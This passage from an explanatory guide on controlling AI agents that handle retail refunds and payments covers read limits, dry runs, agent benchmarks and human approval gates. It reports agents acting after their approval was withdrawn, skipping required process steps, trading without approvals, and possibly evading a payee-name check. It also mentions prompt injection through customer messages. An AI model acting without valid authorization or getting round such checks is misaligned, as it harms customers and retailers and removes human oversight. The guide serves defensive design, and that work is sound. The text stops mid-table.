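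Google published its findings on 26 August. Two days later it warned that the theft extended beyond Salesforce and that customers should treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's AI model made a mistake or that anyone used prompt injection, so the case is much better evidence about agents' credentials than about how well agents behave. The published queries only read data, so making Drift's tokens read-only would not have stopped them.

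### Limiting what an agent can read and send

**Row limits** restrict an agent to certain records. When a customer has logged in, the retailer's software can identify her and return only her orders, whatever query the model sends. Even if she slips an instruction into her message, the agent can reveal only her own data. This is the most useful limit for a support agent, although it fails if a fraudster has taken over her account.

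Stripe's keys cannot limit an agent to one customer's charges, because read access to charges covers listing and searching all of the retailer's charges. The retailer therefore has to enforce the limit in a gateway, or copy the necessary payment data into a database that restricts access by row.

Field limits withhold information the agent doesn't need. To refund the lamp, it needs the items, the prices and the payment's reference number, but not the customer's date of birth.

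Masking hides part of a value. The agent might see only the last four digits of a phone number, which is enough to check that a caller knows the number. Software can also mask passwords and keys in support tickets before the agent reads the text. It won't catch everything, since a password can look like an ordinary word.

An export cap limits how many records a credential can retrieve within a period. The retailer issues 25 refunds an hour, so a cap of 100 customer records an hour would leave some room for other questions. A thief who wanted 10,000 records would need 100 hours instead of one query. But he could still take 24,000 over ten days, the length of the Drift theft, so the cap should also alert someone when the agent reaches it. The retailer should also count the bulk reports that a key can create, because creating one type of report on Stripe requires only a read permission.

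**Removing an agent's ways of sending data out** works best for agents that don't talk to customers. An agent that prepares a weekly refund summary for the finance team doesn't need to open web pages or send email. A support agent has to reply to customers, but the retailer's software can restrict each reply to the address already on the customer's account and remove links and images the retailer didn't supply.

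A commenter quoted on the Model Context Protocol blog proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the software should block any action that could send data out for the rest of the session, or ask a person first. This suits an agent that only occasionally reads text from outsiders. A support agent reads such text in every conversation, so a person would have to approve all its replies.

None of these limits prevents credential theft, but Stripe's *API keys* describes how to make a stolen key harder to use. A shop can restrict a key to its own servers' internet addresses, and Stripe blocks requests from any other address and notifies the shop. Stripe also lets shops block Tor, a network that hides a user's location and that the Drift attackers used. The attackers also connected from AWS addresses, so allowing all of AWS would protect a shop much less than allowing only its own servers.

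Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. An OAuth session on Stripe's MCP server ends after 14 days, even if the agent is still using it. That would help against someone who steals a token and waits to use it, but a theft like the one from Drift could be finished in ten days.

### Draft-only work

With draft-only work, the agent prepares an action and a person carries it out. In a guide to connecting agents to Stripe, VIPS suggests having the agent propose a refund in a ticket comment and an employee issue the refund.

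For the lamp, the draft would contain the order number, the amount of $40, the reason and the part of the return policy that applies. The employee checks it and presses a button that sends the refund with a credential the agent cannot use. The button should copy the amount from the draft, because an employee who retypes 600 amounts a day will eventually enter $400 instead of $40.

A draft-only agent has no permission to issue refunds, so a fault in the drafting system leaves an unposted draft. With an approval gate, the agent's own credential issues the refund, so a fault in the gate may let the refund go through without approval.

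Saving a draft is technically a write, so the agent needs permission to add drafts in one place. The retailer must make sure that no other software acts on them automatically. Customers should not be able to see the drafts either, or they would become another way for data to leak.

The main drawback is staff time, which comes to 10 hours a day at one minute per refund. Customers who write at night also wait until morning. In return, the retailer learns how often the agent would have been wrong, before any of those mistakes costs money.

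### When to grant a write permission

The retailer should save each draft alongside what the employee posted, so that it has a record of every correction. If an agent gets a share *p* of its drafts wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct drafts in a row is about 5%. A run of 300 correct drafts is therefore fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and a run of 3,000 would be similar evidence for a rate below 0.1%.

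| Size of refund | Drafts a day | Days to reach 300 | Days to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 570 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| $100 to $500 | 24 | 12.5 | 125 |
| Above $500 | 6 | 50 | 500 |

The record builds up quickly for small refunds, where one mistake costs little. For refunds above $500, it builds up so slowly that the retailer will probably change the model or the prompt before it is complete, and the count should then start again. Those refunds may reasonably stay draft-only permanently.

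The retailer's agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, so it would probably fail a test of 300 drafts. Letting it issue small refunds could still make sense. Employees take 9.5 hours to post a day's 570 small-refund drafts, which costs $237.50 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour. The wrong refunds among them are worth $171. Even if employees caught every mistake, checking would cost $66.50 more than it saved on an ordinary day. But a fault that made every small refund wrong for a day would put $17,100 at risk, so the permission should come with a limit on the daily total.

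A good record can also be misleading. Employees may post wrong drafts without noticing the errors, so someone else should recheck a random sample from scratch. Correct drafts for honest customers don't show how the agent responds to an attack, so the retailer has to test that separately by sending the agent messages with hidden instructions.

An agent that corrects delivery addresses could get write access after a shorter trial, provided the system keeps the old address and an employee can restore it. Only a person should change a supplier's bank details, however good the agent's record is.

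The retailer should keep each permission it grants narrow. AWS gives similar advice about standing approvals, where a person approves a type of action once and later actions of that type go ahead without review. It recommends tying each approval to a specific command, resource or form of request, keeping it revocable, and either excluding riskier actions or having someone reconfirm their approval at set intervals. For the retailer, a suitable permission would be "refunds under $100, to the original payment method, on orders from the past 60 days". Stripe's key permissions cannot express those conditions, so the gateway has to check them.

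Unused permissions should lapse. Stripe may stop a key from making payouts and transfers if the key has not been used for them in more than 180 days, and the restriction lasts until someone restores access. A retailer could apply a shorter period to its agents, perhaps 30 days.

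## Simulating a transaction before it runs

An agent with permission to issue refunds can still send a wrong one. Simulation lets the retailer see an action's effect, or test the agent's judgment, before real money is at stake. People use the word for several practices that catch different errors:

- Validation checks whether a request is well formed and permitted.
- A dry run computes what a particular request would change, without changing it.
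- A sandbox is a copy of the system with false money, where the agent can act freely.
- In shadow operation, the agent decides on live cases, but the software discards its writes and the company compares its decisions with those of staff.

Only a dry run is transaction simulation in the strict sense. Sandboxes and shadow operation test the agent, usually before it gets write access.

Suppose the agent mistakes the $120 order total for the price of the broken lamp. Validation passes the refund because $120 does not exceed the original charge. A dry run shows that the customer would get back the price of the whole order, which a rule or a person can flag. Sandbox tests show how often the agent makes this mistake with invented customers, and shadow operation does the same with real ones.

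A sandbox is safe only if nothing in it can reach the live system, and PocketOS's test environment did not meet that condition. The retailer's sandbox should therefore contain no live credentials and have no way to email real customers.

In shadow operation, unlike draft-only work, employees decide each case without seeing the agent's answer, so it can't sway them. Someone then has to settle the disagreements. If the agent and the staff each get 1% of 600 refunds a day wrong, independently, they will disagree about 12 times a day, and the staff will be wrong in half of those cases. Treating every disagreement as the agent's error would double its apparent error rate.

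Discarding writes also limits what shadow operation can test. If the agent opens a return case and then looks it up, the live system has no such case, so the software has to return a made-up result. The customer is also replying to the employee, so the agent gets no answers to its own questions. Shadow operation is therefore better for testing a single decision, such as a refund amount, than a long conversation.

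### A dry run of a refund

For the lamp, the gateway receives the agent's tool call and builds the request that it would send to the payment processor. Before sending anything, it looks up the charge and any earlier refunds, computes the result and checks it against the retailer's rules. If the retailer has $9,000 in its balance with the processor, the preview looks like this:

| Item | Preview |
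|---|---|
| Intended change | Refund $40 for one broken lamp |
| Affected records | One charge and one return case, both on order 1182 |
| Amount still refundable | $120 before, $80 after |
| Retailer's balance | $9,000 before, $8,960 after |
| Fees | The processor keeps its fee on the original sale |
| Payee | The card that paid for the order |
| Rule violations | None |

The gateway should compute the preview from the finished request, not from the model's tool call. If the code skipped the conversion to cents or left out the amount, a preview based on the request would show the 40 cents or $120 that the customer would get, while one based on the tool call would still show $40.

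The preview also needs something to compare the result with, and the lamp's price in the order system is a good choice because the model didn't supply it. But a dry run can't establish that the lamp was really broken.

### A dry run of a bulk update

Bulk updates benefit more from a dry run than single-record updates, because one wrong condition can change thousands of records. Suppose a manager asks the agent to give $5 of store credit to the 40 customers whose parcels arrived late on Tuesday. The agent leaves out the date and selects all 4,000 customers who have ever had a late parcel.

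| Item | Manager's request | Dry run of the agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Add $5 of store credit | Add $5 of store credit |
| Affected rows | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total store credit owed, if $10,000 before | $10,200 | $30,000 |
| Fees | None | None |
| Payees | Customers with late parcels on Tuesday | Customers with any late parcel |
| Rule violations | None | More than 100 accounts in one update |

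Many databases can run such a command inside a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The software runs the update, counts the rows, saves a sample of old and new values, and rolls everything back. A rollback undoes only changes in the database. If the update also causes another program to email each customer, 4,000 people may get an email about a credit they will not receive.

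A row count shows when an update is too large, but not when it selects the wrong 40 customers, so an employee should also check some of the records. The real update should use the saved list of customers, because running the search again could include someone who was not in the preview.

### Payee-name checks

A retailer cannot copy the systems that a bank transfer to a new supplier passes through, but it can predict one part of the outcome with a payee-name check. The retailer's bank sends the supplier's name and account number to the bank that holds the account, which says whether they match. This service is called Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the European Union, where payment providers in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025.

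A payee name check usually returns a match, a close match, no match or a notice that the check is unavailable. With a close match, the payer normally sees the account holder's real name. Entering "Smith Lighting" might return "Smith Lighting Ltd".

The name check helps against a fraudster posing as a supplier, because the fraudster's account is probably in another name. It may miss one who has opened an account under a similar company name, and it does not test whether the invoice is genuine or the amount correct. Payers can generally go ahead despite a mismatch. The EU rules also let business customers opt out of the check when they submit payments in a batch, and an agent that prepares the week's supplier payments may well work in batches.

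An agent trying to be helpful could also defeat the check after a close match by replacing the supplier's name with the one the bank returned and trying again. The retailer's software should take the name from the supplier's approved record, prevent the agent from editing it and send anything short of a full match to a person.

### Full simulation on blockchains

Blockchains allow a much more complete preview. A blockchain is a shared ledger, and many blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. A computer with a copy of the ledger has both the balances and the code, so it can run a proposed transaction against that copy, report the result and discard the changes. A shop can't do the same for a card refund, because the card issuer's code and records are private.

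The preview can list the tokens that would leave the wallet, their recipients and the approximate fee. It should also list any permissions the transaction grants. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues) explains that an owner can approve another party to move tokens up to a limit. A transaction that grants a very high limit doesn't change any balances when it runs, but it lets the approved party empty the wallet later.

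Even a perfect simulation of the ledger doesn't show whether the agent will receive what it pays for. Zhang and colleagues list this gap between payment and service as an open problem in agent payments, because an agent can pay correctly for data that never arrives.

### When the preview is wrong

A preview reflects the state of the data when the software computed it. Suppose that after the dry run of the $40 refund, an employee refunds $100 of the same $120 order by hand. Only $20 is now refundable, so the processor rejects the agent's request. If the employee had instead refunded $40 for the lamp, the processor would still accept the agent's request, and the customer would get the money twice. The gateway can prevent this by recording the state of the charge during the dry run, checking it again just before the refund, and holding the refund if anything has changed. The charge could still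 change in the short time between that check and the refund, unless the receiving system can do both in one step.

A dry run also misses effects in systems it doesn't model. For example, the customer's bank may have opened a dispute that the order system doesn't show. A preview that treats the refund's reason as just a label would miss the block-listing that Stripe applies when the reason is "fraudulent".

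The preview can also show a different transaction from the one that runs. In February 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after the signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. Simulating the displayed transaction more carefully would not have helped. The preview has to be generated from the exact data that the system will execute, preferably on a separate machine from the one that prepared the transaction, and the approval has to be valid only for that data.

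### Testing agents in a simulated shop

Dry runs check one action at a time. To measure how often an agent chooses the right action, researchers test it in a sandbox with many simulated customers. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the best-known sandbox of this kind, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents.

The retail version has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all invented. The agent gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A second AI model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.

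When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the only correct one and checks that the agent told the customer every fact she needed. The agent can phrase its answers however it likes, but it fails if it processes a return on the wrong order or with the wrong payment method.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of a harder set about airline bookings. Yao, Shinn and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong input or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25% it made a wrong decision, often because it had overlooked a rule, and in 19% it completed only part of what the customer wanted. The first group matters most for dry runs, because a preview can expose a wrong input in a tool call of the right type.

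Removing the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but lowered its airline score from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of the retail successes therefore seem to have come from common sense about shops rather than from reading the rules. A retailer with an unusual rule in its policy should test specifically whether the agent follows it.

### The chance of succeeding every time

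An average score doesn't show how consistently an agent handles the same problem. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can test several answers and keep one that works, but not refunds, because a shop can't send several and then choose one.

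If an agent succeeds at a task 95% of the time, the chance that it succeeds in eight independent attempts is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. For the retailer's agent, which gets 99% of refunds right, the chance of getting eight right in a row is about 92%. Over a day of 600 refunds, the chance of no errors is 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of an error-free day, the agent would have to average no more than about one mistake in 5,700 refunds.

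Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. The estimate for the task is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With eight successes in ten attempts and *k* = 2, this is 28 ÷ 45, or about 62%. The benchmark then averages these estimates across all tasks.

Because the averaging comes last, raising the average score to the power *k* underestimates pass^k when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time at the rest. Its average score is 95%, which gives about 66% when raised to the eighth power, but its actual pass^8 is about 72%. GPT-4o had a pass^8 of just under 25% on the retail tasks. With the same average score, it would have had a pass^8 of about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it.

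GPT-4o's failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks. This is fairly good news for a shop, because it can find the types of case the agent gets wrong and send them to staff. It could not do this if the errors were spread evenly over all cases.

The model with the best average is not always the most consistent. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which covers assistants in cars, GPT-5.2 averages 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 67%, but Claude has the higher pass^3, a measure of consistency, at 58% against 53%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, which covers data analysis, Inkling 2 Small has the highest average, at 71.3%, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest pass^5, at 62.5%. Neither benchmark involves refunds, but a retailer choosing a model should look at both its average and its consistency.

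### Scores in 2026

Models have improved greatly on the original kind of task. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, which compiles published scores, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026 with 91.9%. This figure is approximate because compiled scores can mix versions of a test. The corresponding pass^8 could be anywhere from about 51%, if all tasks were equally hard for the model, to 91.9%, if it always failed the same ones.

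Sierra has since released two successors, τ²-Bench in June 2025 and τ³-Bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of the researchers. τ²-Bench added technical support for phone customers, who have to carry out some of the steps themselves (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Models have little room left to improve on that test. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*.

The banking tasks in τ³-Bench are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks in which the agent has to find the policy, and even some of its tools, in 698 documents. For example, a customer who has lost her wallet may want the bank to freeze her card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. The best model in the paper, GPT-5.2, succeeded 25.5% of the time, and no model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because the best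 score was still 39.7% when the agents received the right documents at the start.

By December 2026, the best model on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 51.3%, still failing almost half of the tasks. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. These scores are not exactly comparable with those from March, because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a corrected version of the test in August.

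Speech makes customer service even harder for agents. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement reports that text agents with reasoning complete about 85% of the tasks used for comparison, while voice agents complete 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. If an agent mishears a name or email address, it cannot identify the customer, and the later steps fail too. A retailer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that passed its text tests can handle phone calls.

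### False confidence

A correct final database does not prove that the agent behaved properly. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass a task even if it broke the policy by making a return without the customer's confirmation. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline tasks and has an AI model judge whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgment does not affect the score.

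*CXBench* (2026) measured how much this omission can matter. Across seven models, the agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of banking runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 5.7%. Some of the broken rules concern the order of steps. For example, an agent might read a summary of an insurance policy before checking whether the caller may report a claim. The retailer might tolerate that mistake, but not an agent that reads out a customer's address before checking who she is, so its tests should examine the log of tool calls as well as the final database.

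Scores can also overstate a model's ability when the tools enforce some of the rules. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the retail tools in these tests contain 32 policy checks. The written retail policy had two ambiguities, but the tools blocked agents from exploiting either one. According to the airline policy, the software doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so the agent must enforce those rules. A high retail score therefore reflects the model and the checks together, and a retailer cannot expect the same result from the same model using a refund tool without such checks.

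A company's own tests may cover only the cases its developers thought of. In a run described in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI coding agent built a customer service agent for a shop and wrote ten tests for it. The customer service agent passed all ten but scored 59.7% on unseen tests, mostly because those involved parts of the policy that the ten tests didn't cover. This is one run, but human developers can make the same mistake. Someone who didn't build the agent should write some of the tests.

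Simulations can still expose a model that is unfit for the job. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents run a business in a simulated marketplace and pay fines if they trade without required approvals. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. Results this bad are a good reason to reject a model, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety because the marketplace contains only the incentives to break the rules that its designers included.

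### Delay and upkeep

A dry run adds little delay to a refund. If each dry run takes half a second, checking the retailer's 600 daily refunds takes five minutes of computing in total, and no customer will notice the delay when the money takes days to arrive. The delay matters more for a blockchain trade, because the price can change between the preview and the transaction.

Shadow operation takes staff five minutes per refund, compared with one minute for draft-only work. Running all 600 daily refunds in shadow therefore takes 40 more staff hours a day, which costs $1,000 at $25 an hour. Running a random tenth of them would add only $100 a day and still provide 60 independent comparisons. Refunds above $500 are too rare to sample, since even a full month of them yields only 180 cases. If the agent got 1% of those wrong, there would still be a 16% chance that it made no mistakes that month.

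The computing for sandbox tests is fairly cheap. In 2024, one retail task in τ-bench cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. At those prices, running 100 test cases eight times each would cost $488.

Keeping the tests correct takes most of the effort. Yao, Shinn and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions, but still missed some mistakes. Four of the 40 failures they first examined came from a typo or ambiguity in the customer's script. After audits by Amazon and others, Sierra later corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the retail, airline and telecom tasks. The main results on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page come from a curated subset of the 50 airline tasks.

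The retailer will have to do the same work again whenever its policy changes. If it shortens the return period from 60 days to 30, the dry run needs the new rule, and every test with a 45-day-old order needs a new correct answer. An employee should work out the correct answers from the written policy, rather than have software generate them from the rule that the gateway uses. If someone had typed 300 days instead of 30 in that rule, the agent, the dry run and the generated tests would all accept a refund on a 200-day-old lamp.

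## How an approval gate works

When the retailer's agent sends a tool call for a $200 refund, an approval gate saves the call and sends an employee an approval request. It sends nothing to the payment processor until the employee answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts controls on agents into categories, and only one of them, approval at the moment of action, pauses the agent so a person can decide.

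Several weaker arrangements can look like human approval:

| Arrangement | Does the action wait for a person? | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Yes | The action does not happen |
| Notification with a cancel button | Only briefly | The action goes ahead |
| Confirmation question from the model | Only if the model asks and waits | It depends on the model |
| Later audit | No | The action has already happened |

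*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends notifying the user of each medium-risk action and allowing a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel it. That is reasonable for saving an email draft to a folder, but a refund at three in the morning would go through because nobody would read the notification in time.

A confirmation question is part of the conversation, so it appears only if the model generates it. The person answering is usually the customer, who gains from the refund, so a "yes" shows only that she wants the money. An audit comes too late to stop a payment, but it can cover far more refunds than a gate because no customer has to wait for it.

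Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a refund agent that Portia AI built with an approval gate, using its open-source agent framework. The agent reads an email about a broken hoverboard, compares it with the refund policy and decides whether to pay. Just before the tool call that creates the refund, the framework's code pauses and shows a person the request and the agent's reasoning. The refund goes through only if the person types "y"; otherwise the program exits. The developer attaches the pause to the refund tool, so the pause doesn't depend on the model's plan.

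A reviewer may take hours, so a gate for a busy shop also has to store requests. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, the system saves the complete tool call and tells the agent that approval is pending. The agent can keep answering the customer's other questions. After approval, the system runs the saved call, so the model can't substitute a slightly different one. After a refusal, the agent receives the reviewer's reason and can pass it on to the customer, though the retailer should keep some reasons internal, such as suspected fraud.

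### Stripe's two-party approvals

Stripe offers a gate in the system that holds the money. When someone creates a restricted key, Stripe asks what it is for, and choosing agent access tags the key as belonging to an agent. The tag doesn't change what the key permits, but it makes the key subject to a set of default approval rules. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists these rules and the other actions that a shop can add:

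| Action | Whose actions can need approval | Default rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Create a refund | Staff and agents | Yes |
| Cancel a subscription | Staff and agents | Yes |
| Pay out the shop's balance | Agents only | Yes |
| Send an outbound payment or transfer | Agents only | Yes |
| Convert currency | Agents only | Yes |
| Start a payment or subscription | Staff and agents | No |
| Create a credit note or change a customer's balance | Staff and agents | No |
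| Add, change or delete a bank account | Staff and agents | No |
| Invite an administrator | Staff and agents | No |
| Create, change or delete an approval rule | Staff and agents | No |

Stripe's guide to API keys says the defaults also cover changes to the account's configuration, but the list of default rules has no rule for such changes. The retailer should check the rules in its own account and add one for bank accounts if it is missing. The list also has no rule for editing, merging or exporting customer records, so the retailer has to build the gate for those actions itself.

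A rule can set conditions on the amount, on who is acting (staff or agent keys) and on the number of requests within a period. An administrator can combine conditions with "and" or "or", then choose whether Stripe holds matching actions for approval or rejects them. The retailer's rule might hold any refund of $100 or more from an agent's key. The default refund rule has no stated minimum, so a retailer that keeps it should expect 600 approval requests a day.

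Stripe allows only one active rule per action, so the retailer can't have it send refunds of $100 to $500 to the support team for approval, send larger ones to a finance manager and reject any above $2,000. The retailer would have to choose one of these rules for Stripe and enforce the others in its gateway.

When the agent's request matches a rule, Stripe returns an error called `approval_required` and automatically creates an approval request. The retailer's software must treat this error as a pending refund. If it treats the error as an ordinary failure, it may try again or tell the customer that she will get no money. After the approval request is created, the software can attach a justification to it, such as the support case number.

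A designated reviewer approves or denies the request on Stripe's website or in its mobile app. Reviewers can be named individuals or everyone with a certain role, but only named individuals get an email. If a retailer assigns its whole support team by role and names no one, requests could sit waiting because no one knows about them.

Nobody can approve their own request. Stripe treats an agent's key as a separate actor from the account's administrator, so the owner of a one-person shop can review her agent's actions, although she can't have a second person approve her own. By default, only administrators can create or edit the approval rules. The agent must not have access to the approval channel or be able to change the rules.

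Sequence, whose software lets people automate transfers between their accounts, sets approval by key instead of by type of action. Schlacht explains in *Approving agent-initiated transfers* that new keys that can move money require approval unless the user turns it off. An agent with a read-only key can also propose a transfer, such as paying an invoice it has noticed, but no money moves until the user agrees. This is simpler than Stripe's system, but a key's approval setting applies to every transfer, whatever the amount. That suits a person who makes a few transfers a week better than a shop that issues 600 refunds a day.

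### Choosing which actions to review

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate as a sequence of rules. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets through anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the lists judges each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it could do. For the retailer, the lists might look like this:

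| Step | Actions |
|---|---|
| Block | Changing a supplier's bank details; exporting the customer list |
| Allow | Looking up the customer's own orders; refunding less than $100 to the original payment method on an order from the past 60 days |
| Ask a person | Larger refunds; merging two profiles; anything not listed above |

The last entry makes the retailer's list safer than Stripe's rules, which allow any action that no rule mentions. If the retailer gives its agent a new tool for issuing gift cards and forgets to update the lists, the agent's first gift card still goes to a reviewer.

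AWS recommends one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Stricter approval can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day or a sudden rise in requests. A $90 refund might normally need no approval but go to a person if it is the customer's fifth that week.

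Fixed rules should classify requests by risk. AWS warns against relying on a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because a customer's message could lead it to misclassify a request as low-risk. The wording of a message doesn't affect a rule that compares an amount with a limit, such as $850 with $100. A model can still suggest a classification, which the rules then check.

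The amount alone is a poor guide to risk. *Provable Authority*, in which Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe their company ChainIT's payment protocol, puts a payment in the top tier if it is large, goes to a new payee or a changed destination, or cannot be reversed. A $60 bank transfer to a new account would therefore need more checking than a $150 refund to the card that paid for the order.

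Any threshold is a standing approval for everything below it. In effect, someone at the retailer has approved in advance all 570 small refunds made each day. AWS points out that a person granting a standing approval exercises judgment then, rather than when the agent acts. It adds that an approval covering every future action of a type, with no limits on the details, removes human oversight of that type altogether. The retailer's approval is narrower because it sets conditions on the payment method and the age of the order.

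*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn the thresholds from users, so that it stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is a bad way to set a refund limit, because a reviewer who approves everything may have stopped reading, and the software would then ask less often. Instead, a named manager should raise the threshold after checking the record of errors.

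### What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose a customer paid $450 for order 2207, which contained a $250 desk and a $200 chair, and the chair arrived cracked. The approval request should look something like this:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Refund $200 of the $450 paid for order 2207 |
| Payee | The card that paid for the order |
| Evidence | The customer's photo, the chair's price in the order system, the clause of the return policy that applies |
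| Simulated result | $450 refundable before, $250 after; no earlier refund or replacement for the chair |
| Can the retailer undo it? | No |
| Agent's explanation | "The chair arrived cracked and is within the return period." |

The gateway should fill in every row except the last from the saved request and the retailer's own systems. The last row is the explanation, written by the same model that chose the refund, so it probably repeats any misunderstanding behind that choice. If the agent has confused the desk with the chair, its explanation will be worded just as confidently. The photo and the price let the reviewer check the refund independently.

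Payee details matter even more when the agent pays suppliers. Stripe's Model Context Protocol server marks the tools that send or transfer money as needing human confirmation, but not the tool that sets up a new recipient. The person approving the payment may therefore be the first person to see the payee, so the approval request should show whether the retailer has paid this account before.

Too much evidence can be as unhelpful as too little. AWS recommends showing the key facts first and storing the full record, including the agent's reasoning and data sources, where the reviewer can open it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested what to show human reviewers. Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving them the evidence. Adding a summary of the action's consequences reduced unsafe approvals further and sped up decisions, although the size of this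 extra benefit is very uncertain.

A reviewer may also trust a summary that is confident but wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore recommends linking every claim to evidence that the reviewer can inspect and marking any missing information. If the gateway can't reach the warehouse system, the request should show that the gateway could not check for a replacement chair, because leaving out the row would suggest that there was none. Reviewers with the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those with a plain log, so the retailer should count wrongly refused refunds as well as wrongly approved ones.

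### Tying the approval to the exact action

A reviewer approves a specific refund based on specific facts. If the software stores only "order 2207: approved", a later fault could cause it to refund the full $450 even if the reviewer approved only part of it. The gate has to record the approved order, amount, currency and payee, and compare them with the final request before sending it.

Blackburn and colleagues tie each approval to a digest, a short code that software computes from all the details of a payment. Changing the payee or the amount produces a different digest, so the old approval no longer matches. The system that submits the payment computes the digest again from the instruction it is about to send, which catches any change made after approval. Approval of a batch counts only if it covers the digest of each payment.

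The digest can't show whether the facts behind the approval still hold. Suppose the retailer delays all refunds by four hours, and the manager approves the $200 refund for the chair at 10:30. At noon, another employee ships the customer a new chair. When the refund is due at 14:30, the amount, order and card still match what the manager approved, and the payment processor would accept the request because $450 is still refundable. Without another check, the customer would get both a new chair and $200.

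Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out five conditions that an approval must meet at the moment the action takes effect. Applied to the chair, they give the following result:

| Condition | Meaning for the chair | 10:30 | 14:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | The manager has not withdrawn it | Met | Met |
| Current facts | Nobody has refunded or replaced the chair | Met | Not met |
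| Finished dependencies | Any required fraud check is complete | Met | Met |
| Exact match | $200, order 2207, the original card | Met | Met |
| Permitted route | The return case behind the request is still open | Met | Met |

The gate should refuse the refund at 14:30 and send the manager a new request that shows the replacement. She might still approve it if the customer has returned the new chair.

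One approval has to meet all five conditions by itself. Suppose one manager approved the refund before the replacement, and another approved it afterwards as a goodwill gesture but then withdrew her approval. Only the first approval is still in force, and it was based on facts that have since changed. Software that checks each condition separately could count the first approval as in force and the second as based on current facts, and pay a refund that no manager currently supports. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in cases constructed to show it, but the fix is simple: the software has to record which approval each piece of evidence belongs to.

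The gate also needs a rule that specifies which facts matter. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, any change to a ticket cancelled the approval, so the gate refused some valid actions after an unrelated field changed. The retailer's gate should react to a replacement or another refund on order 2207, but not to a corrected spelling of the customer's street.

This last check is difficult with Stripe's gate because Stripe completes the action automatically once a reviewer approves it, and describes no step at which the shop's software can look at the order again. Stripe's check on the refundable amount would not reveal the new chair. The retailer should therefore run its main refund gate in the gateway and use Stripe's as a second barrier for the largest refunds, and for payouts and transfers that a refund agent has no reason to make.

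### Evidence from agent products and experiments

Faults of this kind have occurred in products that people use. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of a fault) about three agent products. The vendors had fixed all 17 faults. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, and none of the three products is a payment system. The advisories do not measure how often approvals fail.

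Santos-Grueiro adapted three retail tasks from τ-bench (an address change, a return and a cancellation) to test what models do when an approval is withdrawn just before their first change. Five models each tried every task once and made the unauthorized change in 13 of the 15 attempts. The benchmark's scoring program gave all 13 full marks because it checks only the final database. When the system checked the approval at the moment of the change, no unauthorized changes went through.

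A larger experiment used 18 tasks with two kinds of change in each. The instructions told the model to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows how many runs ended with the model completing the task without valid authorization:

| Model | No signal of the change | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
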